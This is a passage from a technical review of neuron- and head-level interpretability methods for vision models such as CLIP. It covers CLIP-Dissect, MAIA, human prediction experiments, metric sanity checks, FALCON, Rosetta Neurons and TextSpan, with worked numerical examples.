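CLIP-Dissect needs no human descriptions and no training. It takes a network, a collection of unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, for which Oikarinen and Weng usually used the 20,000 most common English words. The method has three steps:

1. CLIP computes the similarity $P_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every candidate word $j$, as the dot product of their embeddings.
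2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researcher records the neuron's activation on each, averaged over all locations.
3. A similarity function compares the list of activations with each word's column in $P$, and the neuron receives the word that fits best.

The choice of similarity function in the last step matters a great deal. Take three images and the candidates "dog" and "grass", with made-up numbers:

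| Image | Neuron's activation | CLIP similarity with "dog" | CLIP similarity with "grass" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniel on a lawn | 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Football pitch | 3 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Garden path | 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

The spaniel activates the neuron most, and the other two images activate it equally. The activations have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the CLIP column for "dog" and 0.99 with the column for "grass", so the neuron would get the label "grass". Oikarinen and Weng also found that cosine similarity worked poorly, and suspected that it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

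They therefore turned to weighted pointwise mutual information (WPMI), the same kind of score that MILAN uses, but computed it from CLIP's similarities. A softmax first turns each image's similarities into probabilities. With a scale factor of 10, the spaniel image gets 0.62 for "dog" and 0.38 for "grass". The method then compares these probabilities with their averages over the top images of all neurons in the layer. Suppose the layer has two other neurons, whose top images are the football pitch and the garden path, and the method uses only each neuron's top image. The averages are 0.42 for "dog" and 0.58 for "grass". With $\lambda=1$, "dog" scores $\log(0.62/0.42)\approx 0.39$ and "grass" $\log(0.38/0.58)\approx -0.42$, so the neuron gets the label "dog". The version that Oikarinen and Weng prefer, SoftWPMI, uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

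They checked the method on the final layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, where the correct label for each unit is known. These units are class scores, not neurons in the sense used so far. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, SoftWPMI found the right name for 95.0% of the units, while cosine similarity found it for 15.9%. The method labelled five layers in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for Network Dissection.

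Labels for hidden neurons are harder to check. Crowd workers rated how well CLIP-Dissect's labels matched the ten images that activated each neuron most, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5. Labels drawn at random from the word list still averaged 2.61, so the ratings are noisy. The labels mostly fitted the top 0.1% of images, but images from the top 1% or 5% were often only loosely related to them. CLIP-Dissect also doesn't account for where in the image a neuron is active, and it sometimes names an object instead of a simpler property, such as "zebra" for a neuron that probably detects stripes.

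### Using CLIP to describe CLIP

Oikarinen and Weng tested their method on networks trained to classify objects and scenes, so the labels came from a separate model, CLIP. Applying CLIP-Dissect to CLIP's own neurons is partly circular, because the labels can repeat CLIP's confusions and biased associations instead of revealing them. For example, a neuron might respond only to the written word "pizza". As the typographic attacks showed, CLIP also tends to match a picture of that word with the text "pizza", so the neuron would get the same label as a neuron for the food. The label still depends on the single neuron's activations, which it has to fit better than thousands of other words do.

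Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that CLIP-Dissect works well only for concepts and images that CLIP itself handles well. They also note that a better model of the same kind can replace CLIP without changing the algorithm. This only partly addresses the circularity, because a replacement trained on similar captions may make similar mistakes. The final-layer test cannot resolve the problem either, because CLIP has no layer of units with known classes.

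Another answer is to test a description on new images. MAIA (multimodal automated interpretability agent), introduced by Shaham and colleagues in 2024, uses a vision-language model to plan and run its own experiments. The original version used a GPT-4 model with vision, according to *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025). The agent can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit images, and measure the neuron's activation on them. For the neuron above, it could generate an image of a pizza without any writing and find that the neuron stays inactive. The agent's own model may share CLIP's associations, but the neuron's activation on an image does not depend on the agent's model. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA that labels visual concepts after at most 25 rounds of such experiments.

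### Can people predict what activates a neuron?

Zimmermann and colleagues measured interpretability without written descriptions. In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. These reference images were either photographs or feature visualizations. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

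The study covered 767 units from nine models, including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer trained like CLIP on 400 million images. The researchers drew the units at random from many layers, some of which do not follow a non-linearity. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all quality checks.

With photographs as references, participants were right about 80% of the time for every model. If they guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of trials. Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to interpret, and none of the newer models had more interpretable units than GoogLeNet. Feature visualizations helped less than photographs in every model where the researchers tested them. In both CLIP models, units in later layers were clearly easier to interpret than those in earlier layers, a pattern that was much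 weaker in the same architectures trained only on ImageNet.

These results came from the easiest version of the task, in which one new image was among the most activating in ImageNet and the other among the least. The researchers repeated the experiment with less extreme images for the ordinary ResNet-50 and the CLIP ResNet-50. Performance fell sharply even when the positive image came from the 99th percentile of activations, meaning that it activated the unit more than 99% of the other images did. With feature visualizations, participants did little better than chance. The activations formed a single, smoothly declining distribution, so the researchers found no sign that the milder images reflected a separate kind of behaviour.

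The experiment is relevant to Goh and colleagues' 2021 estimate, from a sample of 50, that 76% of neurons in CLIP's last convolutional layer are interpretable. Their percentage is a share of neurons, while the experiment's is a share of correct answers. The experiment supports the claim that many CLIP units respond to something people can recognise, because participants who knew nothing about the model could predict responses to new images. It also suggests that 76% would be too high for CLIP as a whole, since the estimate comes from a late layer. Most importantly, a neuron that seems interpretable from the images that activate it most may be hard to predict on other images.

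Oikarinen and Weng found a similar figure using a different method. They counted a neuron as interpretable if the similarity score of its CLIP-Dissect label was above a cutoff they chose, and 77.8% of neurons in a ResNet-50 qualified. The agreement between the two figures means little, because a different cutoff would change the percentage.

### Sanity checks for the scores

Researchers have used many measures to score neuron descriptions. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 of them by writing each as a function of two lists, one recording the neuron's activation on each image and the other recording whether each image shows the described concept.

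Their introductory example is a neuron that is active only on pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of activating images that show the concept, and precision is the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. (Goh and colleagues used the two terms the other way round.) Intersection over union is the number of images that both show the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For a neuron that activates on pets, "animal" has perfect recall although it is too general, and "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision although they are too specific. Only intersection over union is highest for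 "pet" alone.

The researchers turned this idea into two tests. The missing labels test randomly removes half of the concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too specific. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random images, which imitates a description that is too general. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. To pass, a measure's score had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons, in both real networks and simulations.

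| Result | Measures |
|---|---|
| Passed both tests | Correlation, cosine similarity, F1-score, intersection over union, AUPRC |
| Failed the missing labels test | Precision, inverse balanced accuracy, inverse AUC, mean activation difference |
| Failed the extra labels test | Recall, balanced accuracy, AUC, correlation with top-and-random sampling |
| Failed both tests | Accuracy, Spearman correlation |
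| Inconclusive | WPMI, inverse AUPRC |

AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all thresholds. "Inverse" versions swap the roles of neuron and concept. In top-and-random sampling, half of the images come from those that activate the neuron most.

Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images and a description fits exactly those 10. If a more general description also fits 10 others, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9%, because both descriptions correctly exclude the remaining 9,980 images. Intersection over union falls from 1 to 0.5. When concepts appeared in more than a tenth of the images, every measure except recall passed the simulated extra labels test.

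Cosine similarity passed, although it had performed badly in CLIP-Dissect. The tests used true labels, whereas CLIP-Dissect compares activations with CLIP's raw similarities. Oikarinen and colleagues also found that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Correlation avoids this problem by subtracting the averages first. In the spaniel example, correlation gives 1.00 for "dog" and 0.87 for "grass", so the correct word scores higher. Correlation also did best on units with a known function, although most of these were in final layers, which may differ from hidden layers.

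Many of the evaluations described above rely on measures that failed. The crowd workers who rated CLIP-Dissect's labels saw only strongly activating images, so their ratings resemble recall. The experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues uses a measure close to AUC. A participant who mistakes a dog neuron for an animal neuron will still choose a dog over a car, so the 80% accuracy may overstate how precisely people understood the units.

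MAIA's evaluation resembles the mean activation difference, which compares a neuron's average activation on images with and without the concept. This measure suits generated images because it is insensitive to missing labels. The researcher knows that an image generated from the prompt "dog" shows a dog, but nobody has checked the ordinary images used for comparison, and some of them show dogs too. Because of the same insensitivity, descriptions that are too specific can also score well. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated images to measure precision and human ratings to measure recall, then combining the two into an F1-score. Passing the tests is necessary but does not prove that a measure is good.

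Some work from 2026 has the same weakness. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to improve descriptions step by step and compares them with CLIP-Dissect's by an inverse AUC. For one neuron, its best description is "hen" (0.96) and its second best is "feather boa". If the neuron responds to both, "hen" is too specific, but the measure hardly penalises that. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) reports more accurate descriptions than CLIP-Dissect and MILAN in a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, based partly on its own new measure, the mean activation rate. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses a vision-language model to judge, from the 20 images that activate a neuron most, whether the neuron responds to one feature or several. Top images alone could give a misleading answer, so the paper also checks the judgements with a prediction task on held-out images.

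### What activates a neuron and what the neuron does

All of these methods describe a neuron's input, meaning the images that activate it. They don't describe its output, meaning how the model's result changes when the activation changes. For example, a neuron might be active on pictures of dogs and have output weights that move the image embedding away from the text "cat". "Dogs" would correctly describe its input but omit that the neuron lowers the score for "cat". The description could still get a perfect score on any of the 18 measures, because the measures compare descriptions only with activations.

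Oikarinen and colleagues consider both kinds equally important and think an ideal explanation would cover both, possibly with different texts. They classify Gandelsman and colleagues' 2024 text descriptions of the effects of CLIP neurons as output descriptions. Checking such a description requires intervening on the neuron, for example by ablating it.

Descriptions of a neuron's inputs can carry some information about its importance. Hernandez and colleagues deleted neurons from a ResNet-18 in an order based on their MILAN descriptions. Accuracy fell faster than with random deletion when they deleted neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly when they deleted neurons whose descriptions combined very dissimilar words, such as dog faces and cupcakes. This experiment did not show which classes each neuron supports. In the experiment with misleading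 text, the researchers used descriptions to find 300 candidate neurons, but they still had to remove each one separately and measure the change in accuracy to decide which to delete.

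## 2023: Groups of neurons within and across models

MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and MAIA all describe one neuron at a time. A single neuron is the wrong unit if a model spreads a concept over several neurons or uses one neuron for several concepts. Goh and colleagues had found signs of both in CLIP. It can recognise San Francisco without a neuron for it, and one of its neurons responds to both Philadelphia and the Philippines. In 2023, two teams looked for better units, one by combining neurons within a model and the other by matching neurons across models.

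### FALCON: describing neurons alone and in groups

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, introduced FALCON, which describes the coordinates of a vision network's final representation. They call these coordinates features. In the ResNets they studied, each one is a last-layer neuron averaged over all locations. The networks had learned from images alone or from images with class labels. CLIP was not among them and served only as a tool for finding captions and comparing images. FALCON has four steps:

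1. It finds the ImageNet images that activate the neuron above a high threshold and crops each to the region that matters most for the activation.
2. CLIP compares each crop with a large collection of captions, and FALCON keeps the five closest.
3. Each noun, verb and adjective in these captions gets a score. For every image, FALCON takes the highest similarity of any caption that contains the word, or zero if there is none, and averages these values over the images.
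4. FALCON looks for counterexamples, which are images that barely activate the neuron but have otherwise similar representations. It discards words that also describe these.

For one neuron, the words "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30) scored highest. The counterexamples also showed white dogs, so FALCON discarded both words and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" (a breed with a corded coat) and "corded". In a test with 115 neurons, people preferred FALCON's words 86% of the time and MILAN's description 13% of the time. However, they were asked to choose the words that fit the activating images but not the counterexamples. FALCON selects its words by the same rule, which gave it an advantage.

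Few neurons were suitable for such a description. The threshold was 16 standard deviations above the mean, and the share of neurons that exceeded it on more than ten images ranged from 0.7% in a ResNet-50 trained on class labels to 26% in BYOL, a network trained without labels. Some of these neurons still responded to unrelated things. In DINO, also trained without labels, neuron 1927 responded to rockets and morels, and neuron 763 to fly agarics and corals. The images that strongly activated both neurons showed only morels. Neurons 763 and 1007 together responded to coral patterns.

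To find such combinations automatically, Kalibhat and colleagues listed the neurons above the threshold for each image and grouped images with the same list. They called a group interpretable if it had more than ten images and these were similar enough according to CLIP. This gave 91 interpretable groups in the ResNet-50 trained on labels and between 182 and 293 in five networks trained without labels.

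The examples show that a pair of neurons can be easier to interpret than either neuron alone, but not how often this happens. Many of the groups contain only one or two neurons. Requiring two neurons to be active also selects fewer images, which may be more alike for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would raise the threshold for the single neuron until it selected as many images as the pair. The human tests also did not compare groups with single neurons.

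The researchers also trained a linear map that reconstructs the representation of one network, SimCLR, from that of another, MoCo. They then identified the MoCo neurons with the largest weights for a given SimCLR neuron. These were neurons 139 and 417 for the komondor neuron, and 139 and 246 for a pineapple neuron. In six of the seven published examples, one SimCLR neuron corresponded to two or three MoCo neurons. A concept with its own neuron in one model may be spread over several in another, and one of those may also help represent a different concept.

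### Rosetta Neurons: matching neurons across models

Some neurons have close counterparts in other models. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) compared eight models. Five are discriminative models, which take images as input: CLIP's ResNet-50, a ResNet-50 trained on class labels, two DINO models, and MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images. The other three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a random vector into an image.

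The researchers generated images with a GAN, ran them through a discriminative model and recorded every neuron's activation map, the grid of its activations across the image. They resized the maps to the same resolution and calculated the Pearson correlation between neuron $j$ of the GAN and neuron $k$ of the other model:

$$\rho(j,k)=\frac{\sum_{i,x}(G^{j}_{i,x}-\bar G^{j})(D^{k}_{i,x}-\bar D^{k})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(G^{j}_{i,x}-\bar G^{j})^2\;\sum_{i,x}(D^{k}_{i,x}-\bar D^{k})^2}}$$

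The sums run over all images $i$ and locations $x$, and a bar marks a neuron's average. Two neurons therefore correlate strongly only if they are active in the same places in the same images. Subtracting the averages and dividing by the spread removes differences in scale between models.

Every neuron has a most similar neuron in the other model, even if the similarity is slight. The researchers therefore kept only mutual nearest neighbours, pairs in which each neuron is among the other's five closest. If a GAN neuron had partners in all the discriminative models compared, they treated the set as one Rosetta unit. Several units often responded to the same thing, such as faces, so the researchers merged units whose GAN neurons were mutual nearest neighbours within the GAN.

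With 1,600 generated images, around 50 concepts typically remained for each dataset. The concepts for tench, a fish often held by an angler in ImageNet photos, included the fish, the person's head, hand and shirt, contours, shading and skin tone. The researchers identified the concepts by looking at examples, since the method uses no labels.

The method matched CLIP neurons with neurons in DINO and MAE, which learned without text, only indirectly, by matching each with a GAN neuron. This doesn't ensure that they match each other, because two neurons that each have a correlation of 0.7 with a third can have any correlation between −0.02 and 1 with one another. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, a 2026 follow-up by three of the same researchers and Yasaman Bahri, reports direct matches between neurons in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and neurons in DINOv2. Generated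 images gave about 93% as many matches as real ones.

Many of the neurons found in CLIP can therefore form without training on captions. This doesn't mean that DINO has a Spider-Man neuron, because two neurons can respond similarly to photographs of spiders even if only one of them also responds to the written word "spider".

### Editing images through matched neurons

Dravid and colleagues used the matches to edit generated images. They changed the activation maps of matched neurons in the GAN, then searched for an input vector that made the GAN produce maps like the edited ones. Shifting all the maps moved the object in the picture, and enlarging them zoomed in. Lowering one or two maps emptied a glass of beer or removed the food from a plate. When they took the target maps from a photograph of a dog, a GAN trained only on cats produced a cat in the same pose.

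In one test, 5,000 ImageNet photographs were reconstructed with StyleGAN-XL. Adding matches between its neurons and CLIP's to the search raised the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of pixel accuracy, from 13.99 to 15.20. Using matches with all five discriminative models raised it to 15.42. These modest gains show that the matches contain usable information about an image's layout.

These tests don't show what the neurons do inside CLIP or DINO, because the researchers edited only the GAN's images. They also edited the GAN's neurons indirectly, by searching for a new input vector, because setting the neurons directly had caused visible artefacts. A new input vector changes many other activations too, so the edited neuron may not have caused the change in the picture. Some matches may also be spurious. In one image of a dog with its mouth closed, the matched neurons in StyleGAN-XL and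 DINO were both active where the tongue would normally be.

### Matched neurons in larger models

The 2026 follow-up examined how the number of matches changes with model size. It paired OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and a third family of image models with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The 2023 method had failed on diffusion models, but the follow-up used versions that produce an image in a single step. It also required each neuron in a match to be the other's closest, not just among the closest five.

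The number of matched neurons grew roughly as $N^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of neurons in the model and $\alpha$ lies between 0.5 and 0.7. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many matched ones, so their share falls by 60%. Chance matches can't explain this trend, because untrained networks gave very few matches and shuffling the image locations for one model left only about 20 to 100. The DINOv3 family showed no clear trend, possibly because its training constrains the intermediate layers.

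*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* offers an explanation based on superposition. It assumes that a network must represent more features than it has neurons, and that the importance of the $r$-th most important feature is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1$. Let $s_r$ be the isolation of a feature, meaning how much of the variance in its best neuron comes from that feature, divided by the variance from everything else. The network has a fixed budget of isolation per neuron, and isolating a feature further brings diminishing returns. The best allocation is then

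$$s_r=\left(\frac{r_0}{r}\right)^{\beta}-1\quad\text{for } r<r_0,\qquad s_r=0\quad\text{otherwise,}$$

where the cutoff $r_0$ grows as $N^{1/\beta}$. Suppose $\beta=2$ and $r_0=1{,}000$. Feature 100 has an isolation of 99, so it accounts for 99% of the variance in its best neuron. Feature 500 has an isolation of 3, or 75% of the variance, and features beyond 1,000 have no neuron that isolates them at all. If a match requires an isolation of at least 3, the model has 500 matched neurons. Quadrupling the number of neurons doubles the cutoff and gives 1,000 matched neurons, while the isolation of feature 100 rises to 399.

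The theory predicts that matched neurons become purer in larger models, while most other neurons remain mixtures. GPT-5.4, a vision-language model, made judgements that agreed with this prediction for OpenCLIP. It was 79% accurate in the prediction task on held-out images, where guessing would give 50%. But the theory assumes how the network allocates its neurons instead of deriving this from training. Matching also finds only concepts that have a neuron largely to themselves, so it misses concepts spread over many neurons and anything that attention heads compute without such a neuron.

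### Correlation graphs in vision-language models

Neurons can also form a group because they are active together within one model. He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, using InternVL3-1B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answer questions about images. For each image and question, they built a graph from a layer's hidden states. Each dimension of the hidden state is a node, and the weight of the edge between two nodes is the Pearson correlation of their values across all image and text tokens. The researchers kept at most the strongest 20% of edges.

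The graph's nodes are called neurons, but they are dimensions of the residual stream, not units after a non-linearity. Each one contains the summed output of many neurons and attention heads. Since no single coordinate of the residual stream is special, a model with rotated hidden states could give the same answers but have a different graph.

To test whether the graphs contain information about the task, He and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict answers from the edges and the identity of each node, without the activations. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple geometric objects, its accuracy was 68% with LLaVA, 96% with Qwen and 99% with InternVL. A linear classifier using the same graphs reached 60%, 92% and 98%. Across six benchmarks and three models, the graph network was more accurate in 15 of 18 cases, but neither method exceeded 40% on three of the harder benchmarks.

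The graphs also helped detect hallucinations, answers that don't fit the image. Accuracy was 79% to 91%, compared with about 65% for a classifier that used only the average of the word embeddings. Since this baseline didn't use the model's internal state, the comparison doesn't show that correlations are more informative than the activations they are computed from.

The researchers then changed the hidden states. They defined hubs as the nodes with the largest total edge weight, ignoring signs. Setting the top 1% of hubs to zero reduced accuracy more than zeroing random nodes or those with the largest activations. Scaling a few hubs up or down also reduced accuracy. The model's accuracy therefore depends on the hubs, but these experiments don't show what information the hubs carry. Zeroing a node also removes the constant part of its value, which mean ablation would have kept.

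Another experiment replaced the value of one node with that of a strongly correlated partner, with a random value, or with the partner's value multiplied by −1. Accuracy hardly changed with the partner's value and fell most with the negated value. He and colleagues conclude that the relation between the nodes matters. A simpler explanation is that the replacements changed the node's value by different amounts. If the node's value is 3.0 and its partner's is 2.8, using the partner's value changes the node by 0.2, while using the negated value changes it by 5.8.

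### Four ways to form a group

Researchers can group neurons by label, as Goh and colleagues did with their hand-made families, or by correlation, output direction or matches in another model. (Some later studies instead select neurons by activation statistics, such as how much more active they are for one kind of input.) These criteria can disagree even for four neurons. In this made-up example, the columns for the four images give activations:

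| Neuron | Label | Dog on lawn | Dog on sofa | Empty lawn | Empty sofa | Output direction | Match in a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1, 0) | Yes |
| B | Dog | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| C | Lawn | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| D | Sofa | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | No |

Labels group A with B. Correlations group A with C and B with D (0.83 for each pair, compared with 0.33 for A and B). Output directions group A with D and B with C. Matching across models separates D from the other three but doesn't show which of those three belong together, so Dravid and colleagues needed a further step to merge units into concepts.

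The best criterion for grouping neurons depends on the question. Labels help find all neurons that respond to a topic, provided the labels are right. A match in another model suggests that a neuron did not arise by chance in one training run. Output direction is the only one of the four criteria that describes what neurons add to the model's output, and Gandelsman and colleagues used it in 2024 to choose neurons for locating objects in images.

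Correlation needs no labels, but it depends heavily on the choice of images. Without the picture of the dog on the lawn, the correlation between A and C falls from 0.83 to −0.5. Correlation also doesn't measure how the neurons affect the output. Two neurons with identical activations and opposite output vectors have a correlation of 1, yet their direct effects cancel. A and D have a correlation of −0.17 but push the output in the same direction. A correlation also doesn't show whether one neuron influences the other or both respond to something else in the image. To find out what a group does, a researcher has to alter its neurons together and compare the change in the output with the change from altering other groups of the same size.

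## 2023: Splitting CLIP's output by layer, head and image patch

Grouping neurons shows which of them belong together, but not how much they contribute to CLIP's image embedding. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues split that embedding into contributions from layers, attention heads and image patches, and used CLIP's text encoder to describe these contributions in words. They found that the MLP layers, which contain the neurons, add little to the output directly, and from then on they studied only attention heads.

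### The image embedding as a sum

Each layer of the vision transformer adds its output to the residual stream. The final class token is therefore its starting vector plus everything the layers have added to it. Because the projection $P$ into the joint embedding space is linear, one can project each of these terms separately and then add them up. With $[\cdot]_{cls}$ for the part that belongs to the class token, the embedding of an image $I$ is

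$$M(I)=P\,[Z^{0}]_{cls}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MSA}^{l}(Z^{l-1})]_{cls}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}P\,[\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\hat Z^{l})]_{cls}$$

For ViT-L/14, this gives one starting vector, 24 attention terms and 24 MLP terms. The attention terms split further, because each head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. Head $h$ in layer $l$ contributes, by way of token $i$, the vector

$$c_{i,l,h}=P\,\alpha_i^{l,h}\,W_{VO}^{l,h}\,z_i^{l-1}$$

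An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 256 patches in ViT-L/14. With the class token, that makes 24 × 16 × 257 = 98,688 such vectors, all in the joint embedding space. Adding them over tokens gives the contribution of a head, and adding them over layers and heads gives the contribution of a patch. In a made-up case with two heads and two patches, the dot products with the text "triangle" might be:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Head total |
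|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Head B | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Patch total | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Layer normalisation complicates the sum. Before the projection, CLIP subtracts the mean of the class token's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on all the contributions together. Gandelsman and colleagues measure both values for each image and treat them as constants. The sum is exact for that image, but removing one component's term ignores how the component's absence would have changed the scale of the other terms.

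### Accuracy without the direct effects of MLP layers

The researchers used mean ablation to measure which terms matter for zero-shot classification on ImageNet. They replaced the direct effects of all MLP layers at once by their averages over the validation set, in three CLIP models from the OpenCLIP project:

| Model | Original accuracy | Accuracy with averaged MLP effects | Loss in percentage points |
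|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 70.22% | 67.04% | 3.18 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.25% | 74.12% | 1.13 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.95% | 76.30% | 1.65 |

They then averaged the direct effects of all attention layers up to a given depth. Accuracy hardly changed until they included the last four layers, when it fell drastically. The rest of the study is therefore about those four layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L/14.

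### What the ablation leaves out

The ablation changes only what MLP layers add to the class token's final sum. Later heads still receive everything the MLP layers computed, as part of their input token vectors, so the small losses in the table do not show that neurons are unimportant.

Suppose a neuron adds (6, −3) to the token of one patch. A later head gives this token an attention weight of 0.5, and the head's matrix $W_{VO}$, followed by the projection, keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. The neuron has therefore added (3, 0) to the image embedding, but the decomposition lists this as the head's direct effect. Averaging the direct effects of all MLP layers does not remove this contribution or any influence that neurons have on the attention weights of later heads.

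Even the direct effect isn't negligible in every model. In ViT-B/16, the error rate rises from 29.8% to 33.0%. A neuron can also matter for a few classes while barely changing average accuracy. Gandelsman and colleagues list the omission of indirect effects as a limitation, which their 2024 work on second-order effects partly addresses.

### TextSpan: describing a head with a set of texts

A head's contribution differs from image to image, so a single text rarely describes it. TextSpan, the algorithm introduced in the 2023 paper, looks for a set of texts that together account for most of this variation:

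1. It records the head's contribution for many images.
2. CLIP encodes a pool of candidate descriptions, and TextSpan projects their vectors onto the space that the head's contributions span.
3. TextSpan computes the dot product of every description with every contribution and selects the description whose dot products vary most across images.
4. It removes the selected direction from all contributions and all remaining descriptions, then repeats the third step until it has enough texts.

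Take a head with a two-dimensional output and four images, for which it contributes (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). There are three candidate descriptions:

| Description | Vector | Variance in round 1 | Vector after round 1 | Variance in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 0) | 9 | removed | – |
| Crimson | (0.96, 0.28) | 8.37 | (0, 0.28) | 0.08 |
| Round | (0.6, 0.8) | 3.88 | (0, 0.8) | 0.64 |

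TextSpan first selects "red", which accounts for 90% of the head's variance. It then removes the first coordinate, which leaves little of "crimson", so it selects "round" next. Taking the two descriptions with the highest variance would instead have selected "red" and "crimson", which mean almost the same thing.

The researchers used 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT. To test them, they replaced the contribution of each head in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 with its projection onto 60 descriptions chosen for that head, and replaced every other term with its average. Accuracy was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the original model.

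This figure is limited evidence for the texts because each head in ViT-L/14 works with vectors of 64 numbers. Its contributions vary in only about 64 dimensions, and 60 different directions cover most of that space whatever their labels. Better evidence is that the texts gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every set size from 10 to 60.

### Heads with and without a clear role

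For some heads in ViT-L/14, the first five texts all concern one property. The numbering of layers and heads starts at zero:

| Head | Role | Examples from the first five texts |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 1 | Shape | Semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| Layer 22, head 11 | Colour | Charcoal gray, sepia, red |
| Layer 23, head 10 | Counting | Six subjects, four people, the number 3 |
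| Layer 21, head 11 | Location | Arizona desert, Cyprus, Seoul |
| Layer 22, head 8 | Letters | V, F, D |
| Layer 21, head 3 | None apparent | Timekeeping mechanism, Andorra, sports challenge |

The counting head's texts include both groups of people and written numbers, similar to the mixture that the multimodal neurons of 2021 responded to. A texture head's texts include pointillism, basket weave and houndstooth, but the paper lists the same five texts under layer 23, head 12 in one table and layer 22, head 0 in another.

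Gandelsman and colleagues offer three explanations for heads without a clear role. Some may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack the right description, or several heads may only have a coherent role together. The pool may also make some roles look clearer than they are. The researchers asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of patterns they had found in their first results, such as colours. The list for a head that varies with colour could then be filled with colour texts, which would be impossible for a property with only one description in the pool.

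### Removing backgrounds, finding similar images and locating objects

Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto photographs of land or water. Models tend to rely on the background, so they often misclassify a landbird in front of water. Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan descriptions to identify the heads that encode location, then replaced each head's direct effect with its average across images. In ViT-L/14, this raised accuracy for landbirds on water, the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, from 47.7% to 72.9%. Accuracy for waterbirds on land rose from 66.2% to 77.8%, and the other two groups changed by at most one point.

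Removing heads at random also helped. The best of five trials, each removing ten random heads, raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-L/14 by ten points, to 57.7%. Knowing the heads' roles therefore accounts for about 15 of the 25 points gained, or somewhat more, since an average random trial would have done worse than the best. The gains were smaller in the other models: from 45.6% to 57.5% in ViT-B/16 (52.3% with random heads) and from 37.2% to 43.3% in ViT-H/14 (37.0% with random heads).

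*Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) suggests why removing random heads can help. It ablated the 144 heads in a ViT-B version of CLIP one at a time and found that some ablations improved retrieval, raising mean recall by up to 1.2%. Ablating all of these harmful heads together improved retrieval further. An improvement after ablating a head is therefore weak evidence of that head's role unless it is compared with the effect of ablating other heads.

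Heads' roles can also help with searching for images. The dot product of one head's contributions for two images measures how similar the images are in that head's property. For the same query picture, searching with a colour head returned other black-and-white objects, while searching with a counting head returned pictures with two objects.

To locate objects, the researchers grouped the terms by patch and computed each patch's dot product with a text such as "An image of a dog". They then applied a threshold to the resulting heatmap to outline the object. On 4,276 ImageNet pictures with hand-marked objects, this method classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of six earlier methods. Its mean intersection over union was 54.5%, against 47.5%.

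The terms can also show which patches matter for a single head. In a picture of the Eiffel Tower, the patches that show the tower contributed most to a location head's direction for Paris. This supports the head's location label, but by the last layers a patch's token also contains information that earlier heads brought in from other patches. A heatmap of these contributions therefore shows where the late heads collected the information, which may differ from where it was in the image.

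### Other vision transformers

Most vision transformers have no text encoder, so nobody can compare their heads with texts directly. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, addressed this by training a separate linear map $f_i$ from each component's contribution $c_i$ into CLIP's space, so that the mapped contributions add up to CLIP's embedding of the same image. The loss is

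$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\|f_i^{T}f_i-I\|_F$$

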